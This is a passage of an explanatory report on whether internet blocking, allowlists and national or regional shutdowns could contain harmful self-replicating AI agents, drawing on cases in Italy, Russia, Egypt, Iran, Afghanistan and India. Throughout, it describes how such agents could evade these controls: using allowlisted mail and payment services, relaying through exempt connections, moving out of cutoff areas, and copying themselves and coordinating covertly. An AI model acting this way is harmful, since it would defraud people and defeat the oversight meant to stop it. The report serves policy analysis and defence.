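Italy's Piracy Shield is faster and harder to reverse. Companies that own broadcasting rights enter addresses or domain names into a platform, and providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the regulator checks the request first. In February 2024, a block on a Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October, Google Drive and YouTube failed for several hours after a block on a Google domain they depended on.

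In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues examined a leaked copy of the blocklist and checked it against two public lookup sites. By June 2025, the list contained 10,918 IP addresses, 98.6% of them still blocked. The researchers found 510 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming but were wholly or partly affected, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. Blocks on IP addresses caused 508 of these cases. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't classify another 804 sites.

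Many of the pirates seem to have moved to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues had address records for 6,630 blocked domain names. After the block, 4,039 of them (61%) began using at least one new address that wasn't on the blocklist, though some of these moves may have had other causes. The platform could also block addresses in IPv6, the newer and much larger address system, but it had blocked none.

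The evidence on whether Piracy Shield reduces illegal viewing is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a study that found signs of a decline, while its *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports a limited effect on piracy rates. The blocking probably inconveniences some viewers without stopping the people who supply the streams.

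A harmful agent would often be harder to block than a pirate stream of a live match. The stream has to be easy for viewers to find, so rights holders can find it too. It also loses most of its value if it fails during the match, whereas an agent that sends fraudulent invoices can send them a few days later.

### Allowing only approved sites

An allowlist blocks everything except approved destinations, so the authorities don't have to keep up with new addresses. The quarantine for customers with Mirai-infected devices applied an allowlist of 41 sites to one household at a time. Russia applies a much longer one to the mobile internet of whole regions, and India used one in Kashmir.

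Russia has regularly shut down mobile internet since May 2025, officially because Ukrainian drones use phone masts to navigate. Carnegie Politika (2025) put the average at 2,000 shutdowns a month. To limit the disruption, the Digital Development Ministry and the mobile operators agreed on services that would stay available. The list published in September 2025 included government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger MAX, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025).

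Russia's whitelist mode began as an emergency measure but is now routine. In July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions, according to Aris's *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (2026). In three regions near the Ukrainian border, the share was about 12%. By November the list had grown to more than 900 services, and the minister, Maksut Shadaev, said it was close to the operators' technical limit, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

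The list lets through some sites it shouldn't. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites masked* (2026), the ministry asked hosting companies in August 2026 to move approved services to separate address ranges so that unapproved organisations couldn't share their addresses. One source described sites that register as online shops and later offer VPNs. The list also fails to let through some sites it should. In late July, the website of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, wouldn't load on any of the four big mobile networks, Aris reports.

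Such an allowlist would block foreign cloud models, most model download sites and any update server the operator hadn't gotten approved. But it would leave a self-hosted agent many ways to act. The approved services include Mail.ru for email, the social network VKontakte and the classified-ads site Avito, according to www1.ru (2025). Kommersant also lists SBP, a system for bank transfers. The shop owner's agent could find boxes on Avito, write to the seller and pay through SBP if it had access to the owner's accounts. A harmful agent could send its invoices by Mail.ru, and its copies could exchange instructions in classified ads.

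The provider can't make approved sites read-only for its customers, because reading an advertisement and answering it use the same encrypted connection to the same site. The list would therefore have to exclude every service that accepts messages, posts, orders or payments to contain an agent. Those are the services people most need during a shutdown, and they are the main reason Russia created the list.

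Russia also considered checking who was using the connection. www1.ru's *A "White List" of Digital Services Available When the Internet is Shut* (2025) describes a plan that would have required users to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The ministry had dropped this requirement by the launch. In spring 2026, according to Aris, the head of the mobile operator VimpelCom proposed giving full access to subscribers whom the operator could confidently identify as human rather than drone software. That might work for a SIM card in a drone, but it would work less well for a home where a person and an agent share a line, because the person's behaviour would make the line look human.

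Russia's restrictions also do not cover wired connections, so they would not affect an agent on home broadband. A government that wanted to contain agents would have to apply the list to wired connections too.

### When the destination refuses

Websites, mail services and banks can be far more selective than internet providers, because encryption doesn't hide customers' requests from them. A bank can see the account, amount and recipient of each transfer, so it can reject one and accept the next, whether the request comes through a home line, a phone or a VPN.

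Some websites already refuse visitors from certain countries. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) found 524 that did so among 85,421 popular sites hosted by Cloudflare. Blocking by country is crude, but it affects only the sites that choose to do it.

Limiting how fast each account can act is more useful against agents. Suppose a mail service lets each new account send 100 messages a day. An agent with one account would need 100 days to send 10,000 fraudulent invoices. With 100 accounts it would need one day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. Services can make them harder to get by requiring a phone number or an identity document, though this also burdens honest customers and excludes people who don't have one.

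CAPTCHAs can slow automation too. One on the Italian regulator's lookup site forced Sommese and colleagues to check 7,624 addresses by hand. An agent whose model can interpret images may pass some of these tests, and its owner can solve the others.

If agents identified themselves, a site could set separate limits for a particular agent or block it after abuse. The simplest method is a line of text in each web request that names the program, but any program can send a false name. Under a newer scheme called Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a second key that sites use to check the signature.

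Companies can do something similar for agents inside their own systems. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions for specific tasks and login credentials that expire.

A signature can prove that a request came from a particular operator, but a harmful agent doesn't have to sign anything. It can use the owner's browser and accounts and appear to be the owner. A site could refuse all unsigned automated visitors, but it would first have to distinguish them from human visitors, which *Known By Their Actions* didn't test.

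Fraudulent invoices are probably easiest to disrupt at the bank account that receives the money. If the bank freezes it, further invoices earn nothing until the operator opens or borrows another account. An agent that breaks into other computers doesn't need a bank account or the target's permission. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that existing cyber defences still work against that kind of agent, but that defenders will have to cope with much faster attacks.

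## What happens when a government disconnects a whole country?

An agent can still use the sites that an allowlist leaves open. A government could block those too by ordering an internet shutdown, which cuts off network access in an area or a whole country. Governments have ordered shutdowns to control protests and, in wartime, supposedly to keep out foreign attackers. None of the shutdowns below targeted AI agents, but they show how fast a country can disconnect and what keeps working afterwards.

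### Egypt in 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Two days later the government ordered a complete internet shutdown in the country, which had 80 million people and 23 million internet users. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2011), using public BGP records, test packets and a darknet like the one that picked up Mirai infections.

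Egypt's networks went offline by withdrawing their BGP routes, each covering a block of neighbouring IP addresses. At 20:00 GMT on 27 January, 2,928 Egyptian blocks were visible. Over the two hours from 20:24, 236 blocks disappeared in small losses. About 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12. At 23:30 only 176 remained.

One provider, unnamed in the paper, kept all 83 of its blocks. Its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, and some observers guessed that the government had spared it for that reason. On 31 January, almost four days into the shutdown, its blocks disappeared too, nearly all at once. A few of the state provider's blocks stayed reachable through foreign carriers. Egypt's few IPv6 routes also stayed reachable, probably because somebody overlooked them. During the shutdown, about 1% of test packets reached a responding machine in Egypt,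 compared with 16 to 17% on a normal day.

The first routes came back on 2 February at 09:29 GMT, and more than 2,500 blocks were visible again within 27 minutes. The shutdown had lasted five and a half days.

The shutdown was quick because few organisations had to act. Only a few large companies had international connections, and the state owned much of the infrastructure. Most or all of the undersea cable circuits led to a single building, the Ramses Exchange, which housed both the state telecoms company's main facility and the region's largest exchange point.

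### A worm and a botnet during the shutdown

Withdrawing a route stops packets from coming in, but it doesn't always stop them from going out. Many Egyptian PCs had Conficker, a worm that scans the internet for new computers to infect without needing commands. Some kept scanning from networks that nobody outside could reach any longer.

On 31 January a botnet with machines all over the world began a coordinated scan. The Egyptian machines took no part at first, apparently because the order couldn't reach them, but they joined in after the routes returned.

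Like the worm, a self-hosted agent can work without orders, but it can do little if it can only send packets. It needs replies to load a web page, hand an email to a mail server, or copy a 5-gigabyte model to another computer by any ordinary method. Withdrawing routes would therefore hinder an agent more than it hindered Conficker. The botnet's return is more worrying, because an agent could resume in the same way.

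### Did the shutdown weaken the protests?

Egypt's shutdown clearly didn't end the protests. Dainotti and colleagues note that they intensified and continued after the internet returned, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist, argued that the disruption itself had made the unrest worse.

Slee (2011) summarises the model behind this argument. People in a social network decide whether to protest based on what their contacts are doing. Each person joins in when activity among their contacts reaches a certain threshold, and a few people with a threshold of zero start the protest. Suppose a woman will join when half of the people she hears from have joined. Online she hears from ten people, two of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. If the shutdown leaves her with three contacts on her street, including those two, she goes out.

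However, the same model can produce the opposite result, because she stays at home if the two protesters are among the contacts she loses. The argument therefore depends on what happened in Egypt. Hassanpour's main evidence is that the protests grew and spread to more places on 28 January, within a day of the shutdown.

There are other possible reasons for that growth. The protests were already three days old, and 28 January was a Friday, when most Egyptians were off work and many went to midday prayers. People without the internet could also follow events on television. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) reports that almost every minute of the uprising was on air, so the shutdown was far from a complete loss of information. Gerbaudo's *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (2013) also describes the shutdown as having helped to mobilise people. That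 may be right, but nobody can compare what happened with what would have happened if the internet had stayed on.

An agent wouldn't react to a shutdown the way angry citizens do. But a government would need help from many of those citizens to remove agents from homes, and a shutdown could make them less willing to give it.

### Iran's domestic network

Libya tried two methods in February and March 2011. On two nights, the state network withdrew its routes within minutes. In a later shutdown of almost four days, all the routes stayed up while a filter discarded the packets. Unlike withdrawing all routes, filtering lets a government allow chosen traffic through. Iran now uses filtering.

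Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A research institute runs a second, much smaller gateway, mostly for universities. Iran also has a domestic internet, the National Information Network, which can run without foreign connections. Madory (2026), an analyst at the internet measurement company Kentik, explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that it was built on private addresses, which computers outside the network cannot reach. If TIC discards foreign traffic, an Iranian customer can in principle still use an Iranian bank's website.

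In November 2019 Iran still relied partly on withdrawing routes. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology's internet outage tracking project IODA, describes a near-complete shutdown from the evening of 16 November to the morning of 21 November, with large differences in timing between providers. Most Iranians could reportedly still use the domestic network.

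During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's internet routes stayed up, but filters at the gateway cut foreign traffic by about 90%, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The domestic network also stayed up. The paper puts the length of the disruption at about two weeks and the outage monitor IODA puts it at four days, presumably because the restrictions came in phases.

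Iran's January 2026 shutdown came during nationwide protests. By Madory's account, traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC on 8 January and had almost stopped by 18:45. About 98% of the country's IPv4 address space still had routes, so Iran would have looked connected to anyone watching only BGP. This time the domestic network and the special SIM cards of privileged users failed too. Project Ainita, a group that follows Iran's internet, thought the authorities had acted in a rush. Access to some approved services returned on 18 January. Sources put the shutdown's length at 10 to 20 days, depending on which stage of the recovery they treat as the end.

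The next shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes, and lasted until 26 May. NetBlocks, another monitoring group, counted 2,093 hours, or about 87 days (Dovhaniuk, 2026, *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*). The authorities kept much of the domestic network running. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that they restored a version of Google Search limited to domestic content. The day after the shutdown ended, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, but Kentik put traffic at only about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Many devices were connected again, but filters and slow service still kept people from using them as before.

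### Who kept access in Iran

Iran exempted certain people and organisations from the start of the second shutdown in 2026. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) describes "white SIM cards" that gave officials, state media figures and other government allies unfiltered access. In April the government formally introduced Internet Pro, which sells access to the global internet to approved businesses and other selected users. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that some Iranians shared their exempt connections and that the government cracked down on this.

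Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, looked for machines that scanners abroad could still reach. The number fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000 from late March to early April. The largest group still reachable, about 2,500 machines, was in a mobile operator's core network, and another 1,228 belonged to HostIran, a hosting company. Some of the others had never been behind TIC's filter. Traffic to ArvanCloud, a content delivery network, went almost entirely through its sites abroad.

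Counts like these are easy to misread. IPinfo (2026), a company that maps internet addresses, found that universities were among the networks that held up. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that most of the machines that seemed to be at universities didn't exist. They attribute the answers to a device at the Iranian gateway that responded to one kind of scan for whole address blocks, including addresses that no machine can have. Their explanation is more convincing than IPinfo's because every answer was identical down to the byte. These false answers made the number of visible machines appear to rise sevenfold in the middle of the shutdown, while the researchers' own probes found no change. A government that used scans to check whether a shutdown had cut off a harmful agent could also mistake false answers for working machines.

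### Afghanistan in 2025

Afghanistan has no filtering system like Iran's. Madory told DW, the German broadcaster, that the Taliban can instead order telecom companies to disconnect. They first cut fibre-optic networks in individual provinces, officially to prevent immorality. Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025) shows traffic in Balkh falling on 15 September, and as many as 15 provinces lost service.

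Afghanistan's nationwide shutdown began on 29 September at 12:38 UTC (Madory, *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"*, 2025). Routes and responses to probes fell together, and the responses dropped below 5% (IODA, *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan*, 2025). The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) reports that for 48 hours nobody in the country had internet access or could make mobile calls or send text messages, but CPJ's *Taliban government must restore internet access across Afghanistan now* (2025) reports that mobile internet still worked on the first day. The Internet Society (2025) gives a total of nine and a half days, which may include some of the provincial cuts.

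The nationwide shutdown seems to have had no exemptions like Iran's. But in some earlier provincial cuts, government offices, banks, consulates and UN offices got their connections back before everyone else.

| Shutdown | Approximate length | Measured loss | Domestic services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 5.5 days | Visible address blocks fell from 2,928 to 176 | Not measured |
| Iran, November 2019 | 5 days | Share of address blocks with routes fell from 85% to 55% | Mostly available |
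| Iran, June 2025 | 4 days to 2 weeks | Foreign traffic fell by 90% | Available |
| Iran, January 2026 | 10 to 20 days | Responses to probes fell to 3% | Down at first |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | 87 days | Responses to probes fell to 3% | Partly available |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | 2 days | Responses to probes fell below 5% | Down |

The last column is the least certain because monitoring groups measure connections from outside a country and learn about domestic services mostly from residents' reports and indirect signs.

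### What an agent could still do

Suppose the several thousand machines of case B are in a country that cuts its international internet connections, as Iran did from February 2026. Agents that use a foreign cloud model stop working. Agents that run a local model can no longer reach victims or update servers abroad, but they can still reach everything on the domestic network. They can send fraudulent invoices to local firms through a local mail service, receive the money in a local bank account and coordinate through domestic websites.

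Copies in other countries lose only their contact with the copies inside the disconnected country. In case C, a national shutdown would protect people on each side of the border from copies on the other, but the agent could continue to spread on both sides.

A shutdown that also stops domestic traffic, as in Afghanistan, would contain agents much better, because they could reach only machines in the same building or on the same private network. But Afghanistan's authorities ended theirs after two days, and Iran began to restore domestic services after about ten. Banks, shops and hospitals depend on these services, so it would be hard to keep the services off for as long as it takes to find and clean thousands of computers.

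A partial restoration could allow agents that rely on cloud models to work again. When Iran reopened a limited internet in late January 2026, the approved foreign services included Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT, according to Aceto and colleagues. The list may not have included the software interface that an agent program needs to reach a provider's model, but an agent with a browser could probably have used the ChatGPT website.

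The organisations most likely to get an exemption are also plausible places for an agent to run. Banks, ministries and data centres have powerful computers, and an agent on one of them could keep both its foreign and its domestic connections. It could also relay traffic for copies elsewhere, much as Iranians shared their exempt connections with each other. A government could inspect these machines before exempting them. That would be far easier than inspecting every home, but the government would have to do it before the shutdown or leave the banks offline while it checked. In Iran, a trial scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce made applicants prove their identity in person and promise in writing not to misuse the connection, but neither step would reveal what software was running on their computers.

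Slowing the network down instead of cutting it off might be counterproductive. In the days before the January shutdown, local disruptions made connections in Iran unreliable. Aceto and colleagues found that traffic Cloudflare classified as human fell to about 35% of its maximum by 4 January, while the share from automated programs rose. They attribute this to people giving up on bad connections when programs mostly don't. Cloudflare's classification is imperfect, and one of those days was a public holiday, but it makes sense that an agent would keep trying a bad connection for longer than its owner would.

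### Which countries could disconnect quickly?

Libya could disconnect at least as fast as Egypt in 2011, because it had only two undersea cables, both landing in Tripoli, and one state-owned network dominated the country. Iran could do it in about two hours in 2026. Iran's history suggests that control over the gateway matters more than the number of cables. In 2019, when individual providers carried out much of the shutdown at different times, route withdrawals continued for days. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared different kinds of provider in January 2026, they found that all had lost a similar share of their visible machines, which fits a single block at TIC. Afghanistan ordered its telecom companies to disconnect, and most of the country went offline within an afternoon.

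In all four countries, the government owned the main international links or could dictate to the companies that ran them. The United States and Germany are different because many private companies there run their own international links. A government would have to identify all of these companies and get each of them to act. That could take a long time even with a clear legal order, as the EU's uneven blocking of Russian media suggests.

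The shutdown would also have to be thorough, because BGP reroutes traffic when a path disappears and another is available. Dainotti and colleagues found a small example in Egypt, where traffic for one address block had always gone through one foreign carrier but switched to a second when the shutdown began. In a country with hundreds of international links, the last few to stay up could keep many networks reachable, though they would soon be overloaded. An agent that sends a few emails an hour needs very little capacity, so it might keep working on a connection too slow for most people to use.

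## What do India's regional shutdowns show?

A government can also disconnect a single district, or a few streets, and leave the rest of the country online. India has ordered more internet shutdowns than any other country, and almost all of them were regional. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) counts more than twice as many in India as in Iraq, which comes second. If a harmful agent ran on several thousand Indian computers, as in case B, the government would already have the legal powers and technical means to cut off the areas where those computers were.

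### From the order to the phone mast

The Department of Telecommunications set out the current procedure in the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, published in November 2024. Normally only a national or state home secretary, the senior civil servant in the home ministry, can order a shutdown. If that isn't feasible, another authorised senior official can sign the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Every order must give reasons, define the area and type of service, and last no more than 15 days.

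Each telecom company appoints someone in every state or service area to receive shutdown orders. A police officer of at least superintendent's rank sends each order in writing or through a secure electronic channel, and the company carries it out. A committee of three senior civil servants has to meet within five days and can cancel the order, although all three work for the government that issued it.

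The earlier rules, from 2017, worked in much the same way. Swarajya's *Who can order suspension of telecom services in India* (2017) describes the same restriction of the power to order suspensions to home secretaries, and PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* found the draft 2024 rules similar to the 2017 rules.

Most orders affect only mobile data. IndiaSpend's *100 Internet Shutdowns In A Year Not A Good Sign* (2020) reports that this was true of 301 of the 381 shutdowns between 2012 and early January 2020, using figures from the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), a legal non-profit in Delhi. SFLC.in explains that almost 95% of India's internet users go online through a mobile connection, so cutting mobile data disconnects nearly all of them. Leaving the fixed lines on presumably spares offices, banks and hospitals some of the disruption.

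Mobile data is easy to cut by area, too. A phone connects to a nearby mast, and the operator can switch off data at the masts in one district while masts elsewhere keep working. A mast's coverage doesn't stop exactly at the district boundary, so some people just outside it probably lose service as well.

### Two counts of the same shutdowns

SFLC.in and Access Now, an international digital rights group, count India's shutdowns. The Access Now figures below come from The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026), and the SFLC.in figures come from Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026).

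| Year | Access Now | SFLC.in |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 136 |
| 2019 | 121 | 109 |
| 2020 | 108 | 132 |
| 2021 | 108 | 100 |
| 2022 | 85 | 77 |
| 2023 | 116 | 96 |
| 2024 | 84 | 60 |
| 2025 | 65 | 54 |

Shutdowns have clearly declined since 2018 by both counts, and the decline seems to be continuing. NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026) reports that SFLC.in had recorded 32 shutdowns in 2026 by 10 October. SFLC.in counted 54 in 2025. NDTV's comparison makes the drop look larger because it uses Access Now's 2025 figure of 65.

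Access Now's totals are usually higher because it uses a broader definition. SFLC.in counts only government orders that cut off the whole internet in an area, whether on mobile networks, fixed lines or both. Access Now belongs to a coalition whose definition also covers disruptions that make communications "effectively unusable", according to the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) also counts blocks on individual platforms.

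SFLC.in's method can also raise its count. WebJosh's *Internet shut down 60 times in 2024, fewer than last year* (2024) reports that SFLC.in counts each extension as a new shutdown, and SFLC.in's *Internet Shutdowns Tracker* does list consecutive days in the same district separately. That might explain why SFLC.in's total was higher in 2020. But SFLC.in can't be applying this rule strictly, because it counted five shutdowns in central Delhi in July 2026, when the government issued seven orders.

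Neither count reflects how long a shutdown lasted or how many people it affected, so an eight-hour shutdown in a few streets can count as much as a week-long shutdown of a whole state.

### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

India's longest shutdown began in Jammu and Kashmir on the evening of 4 August 2019, just before the national government revoked the region's special constitutional status. The government described the shutdown as preventive. It lasted 552 days, but the restrictions changed several times, as SFLC.in recounts.

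| Date | What people in the Kashmir valley could use |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | No landlines, mobile phones or internet |
| Later in 2019 | Landlines, but no mobile internet |
| January 2020 | Slow 2G data for verified users, approved sites only |
| March 2020 | 2G data on verified SIM cards, without the list of approved sites |
| February 2021 | Fast 4G data again |

The authorities restored 2G in January 2020, cut it again the same day because of security concerns about a national holiday, and brought it back later that month. After March, two districts, Ganderbal and Udhampur, got 4G back before the others.

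The slow stage would have hindered agents much more in spreading to new machines than in sending fraudulent invoices from machines they already ran on. At 200 kilobits per second, a plausible speed for 2G, a 5-gigabyte model takes more than two days to copy and a 500-gigabyte model takes more than seven months. A 20-kilobyte email with a fraudulent invoice takes about a second to send.

### What the Supreme Court required

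Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the Kashmir shutdown in court. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet. A government can still restrict them, but a shutdown must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work, and proportionate, meaning that it doesn't do excessive harm for what it achieves. The court also required governments to publish their orders so that people can challenge them, and ruled out indefinite shutdowns. It told the authorities to review their orders in Kashmir, but didn't restore the internet there itself.

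The 2024 rules include versions of these requirements. An official must consider whether other reasonable means would work before signing an order, and the government must publish the order.

The 15-day limit applies only to a single order, so an official can prolong a shutdown by signing another order when one expires. In 2023, the government of Manipur, a state in north-east India, had already used a series of short orders this way. It cut off the internet across the state on 3 May, after violence broke out between ethnic communities. According to Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025), the shutdown affected about 3.2 million people and lasted 212 days under 44 orders, an average of less than five days each. SFLC.in says the shutdown lasted 200 days and ended on 18 October, but its own account continues to 3 December, so the 212-day figure is more believable.

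In July 2023 the Manipur High Court ordered the state to restore broadband with safeguards and to reconnect selected mobile numbers. SFLC.in estimated that fewer than 4% of people had access to broadband, so restoring it did little for most of them. The mobile shutdown continued, apart from three days in September. Outlook India's *How Frequent Are Internet Shutdowns In India* reports that in December the court criticised the government for ignoring its orders to reconnect areas without violence. The state lifted the shutdown in those areas.

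### Delhi in 2026

The shutdowns in Delhi covered much smaller areas. In July 2026 students and other protesters gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation over a leaked exam. On 20 July the government told mobile companies to cut data there from 10:00 to 18:00. It issued six more orders over the next five days, all covering a radius of 1.5 kilometres, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026). The minister resigned on 25 July. Mobile data returned shortly afterwards, before the last order expired and apparently before the companies received a formal order to restore it.

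On the evening of 20 July, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that no authority had published the order. Without a published order, nobody outside the government and the companies could know who had issued it, on what grounds, or exactly where and for how long it applied. SFLC.in challenged the July shutdowns in the Delhi High Court.

Governments publish some shutdown orders. SFLC.in's tracker links to a copy of the order for all ten shutdowns it lists from February to April 2025. But publication is the easiest requirement to check, and a published order may contain no evidence that milder measures would have failed.

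Another shutdown in Delhi reached the Supreme Court within days. To prevent disorder at a protest against the head of the election commission, the government cut mobile data within 4 kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of government, for 24 hours from the evening of 9 October 2026. On 11 October the court directed the authorities to keep internet services running, according to Business Standard's *SC directs normal Metro, rail services amid Delhi protest petitions*. It also issued contempt notices to the home secretary and others over earlier directions. *Home Secy Apologises To SC After Contempt Notice, But Defends Internet Ban* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the home secretary apologised but asked the court to allow lawful shutdowns where necessary.

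### Do the shutdowns prevent unrest?

The government argues that the internet helps rumours spread and people organise violence. In Manipur it said the shutdown would stop "misinformation and false rumours" on social media. In October 2026 the home secretary called the Delhi shutdown proportionate to the scale of the situation and the need to prevent disorder. He added that it covered a defined area for one day and left Wi-Fi and broadband on, and he cited the police's experience on 20 July, according to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026).

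The Tribune's *CJP protests* reports that Delhi's police commissioner told the court that police measures had helped avert major disorder. They may have helped, but the effect of the internet shutdown is hard to isolate because the police had also refused permission for the protest, and 47 of Delhi's 303 metro stations were closed or restricted. In July, the protesters stayed through repeated shutdowns until the minister resigned.

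In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the best-known study of the question, the political scientist Jan Rydzak compared daily records of Indian protests with the dates of shutdowns. Violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful demonstration takes more planning and communication than a riot, so people who can't coordinate may turn to violence.

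It is hard to establish that the shutdowns caused the violence, because officials order them where they already expect trouble. SFLC.in classified 234 of the 381 shutdowns up to January 2020 as preventive. Pankaj (2026), in *Datanomics*, reports that protests triggered 47% of India's shutdowns in 2025 and communal violence triggered 24%.

Suppose the police expect ten riots in one district and two in another, and they cut off only the first. If the shutdown prevents four riots, the first district still has six, three times as many as the second. Comparing the two districts would make the shutdown look harmful even though it worked. Daily data help because they let a researcher compare the same place before and during a shutdown. That comparison can still be biased, since the police may order the shutdown on the day they expect the violence to get worse.

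It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, as when officials credit a preventive shutdown for calm that would have occurred without it. Rydzak's result is a good reason to doubt that shutdowns calm protests, but it doesn't prove that they inflame them.

### Cutting off a region to contain an agent

The practical details of the Indian shutdowns are a better guide to how well a regional cutoff would contain an agent than the evidence on unrest, which has little bearing on that question.

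A typical Indian shutdown would leave many of the machines that run agents online. Someone who runs a model at home on a computer with a powerful graphics card probably has a fixed line, and the cutoff around Raisina Hill left fixed lines working. India can also cut fixed lines. SFLC.in's tracker lists shutdowns of both mobile and fixed connections in Kishtwar and Kathua districts in early 2025, and the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists another in the town of Chomu that December. An order against agents would have to cut both, which would disrupt everyone else in the area more.

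A shutdown would also have to cover the area where the agents are running. Suppose case B involves 5,000 machines in India, spread in proportion to population. Manipur has 3.2 million of the country's roughly 1.4 billion people, so it would have about 11 of the machines. A complete shutdown there would disconnect millions of people and leave the agents on about 4,989 machines online.

The result would be different if the machines were concentrated in one place, for example because the agent was hidden in accounting software sold by a local firm. If 4,000 of the 5,000 were in one district, cutting off its mobile and fixed connections would contain most of them while the cutoff lasted. But the authorities would need to know the machines were there. If they learned this from IP addresses in victims' complaints, the internet providers could often use the same addresses to identify the customers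 and quarantine their lines one by one. A regional cutoff would then be useful mainly in the hours or days before the providers had finished.

A regional shutdown could also be useful where many mobile customers share an IP address and the provider can't tell them apart. The authorities might then know which district the agents are running in but not which homes.

An operator who knows about the cutoff can leave the area. Dipak Birolia, a cotton trader in the south Indian state of Telangana, told SFLC.in that during a shutdown of more than a month he travelled 40 kilometres a day to a neighbouring state to get online and file export papers. Someone who earns money from an agent could make the same trip once and leave the computer there, or take only a copy of the model on a disk and run it on another machine. Around Raisina Hill, the trip would have been at most 4 kilometres.

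Owners who don't know about an agent on their computer have no reason to move it, but some will carry their laptops out of the area anyway. The other agents can resume when the connection returns, unless somebody removes them during the shutdown.

That would mean searching homes or getting the owners to help. In December 2025, local authorities in Jammu and Kashmir prohibited unauthorised VPNs for two months, and police searched people's phones for them and reportedly penalised about 800 users. An agent would be harder to find than a VPN app, because its program can have any name and may look like ordinary software. Without a list of addresses, the police would also have to search many homes. If the district had 500,000 homes and 4,000 of them had the agent, officers who chose homes at random would search about 125 for every agent they found.

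## Could the whole internet be shut down?

In case C, where the agent is spreading around the world, copies abroad could reinfect a disconnected country once it reconnected. A government that feared a catastrophe might therefore want to shut down the internet everywhere at once.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether the United States could shut down the whole internet alone and on short notice (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025). He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

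The AI in his scenario has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a large scale and can function without human maintainers. That is far beyond a 5-gigabyte model on a laptop, so some of his objections matter less for the agents that could spread most easily in 2026. A shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. He considers three methods, which a government could combine: withdrawing the routes between networks, disabling the domain name system and disconnecting the physical links.

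### Withdrawing the backbone's routes

A few very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, form the backbone of the internet. They own infrastructure in several countries and carry each other's traffic for free, so they can reach every other network without paying anyone. Smaller providers pay them, directly or through other companies, to carry traffic to distant networks.

In the first method, all the Tier 1 providers would withdraw their BGP routes almost simultaneously, much as Egypt's networks did in 2011. Vermeer expects this to make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Alternatively, the providers could reject all the routes their neighbours announce. They could prolong the outage by ignoring withdrawals, so that traffic kept following routes that no longer worked. This happened by accident during a major outage in 2020.

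The main technical difficulty is that BGP looks for another route when one is withdrawn. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) explains that a router stores the routes it has learned from each of its neighbours. If one neighbour withdraws the best route to a destination, the router switches to another stored route and tells its other neighbours. It passes on the withdrawal only if it has no alternative.

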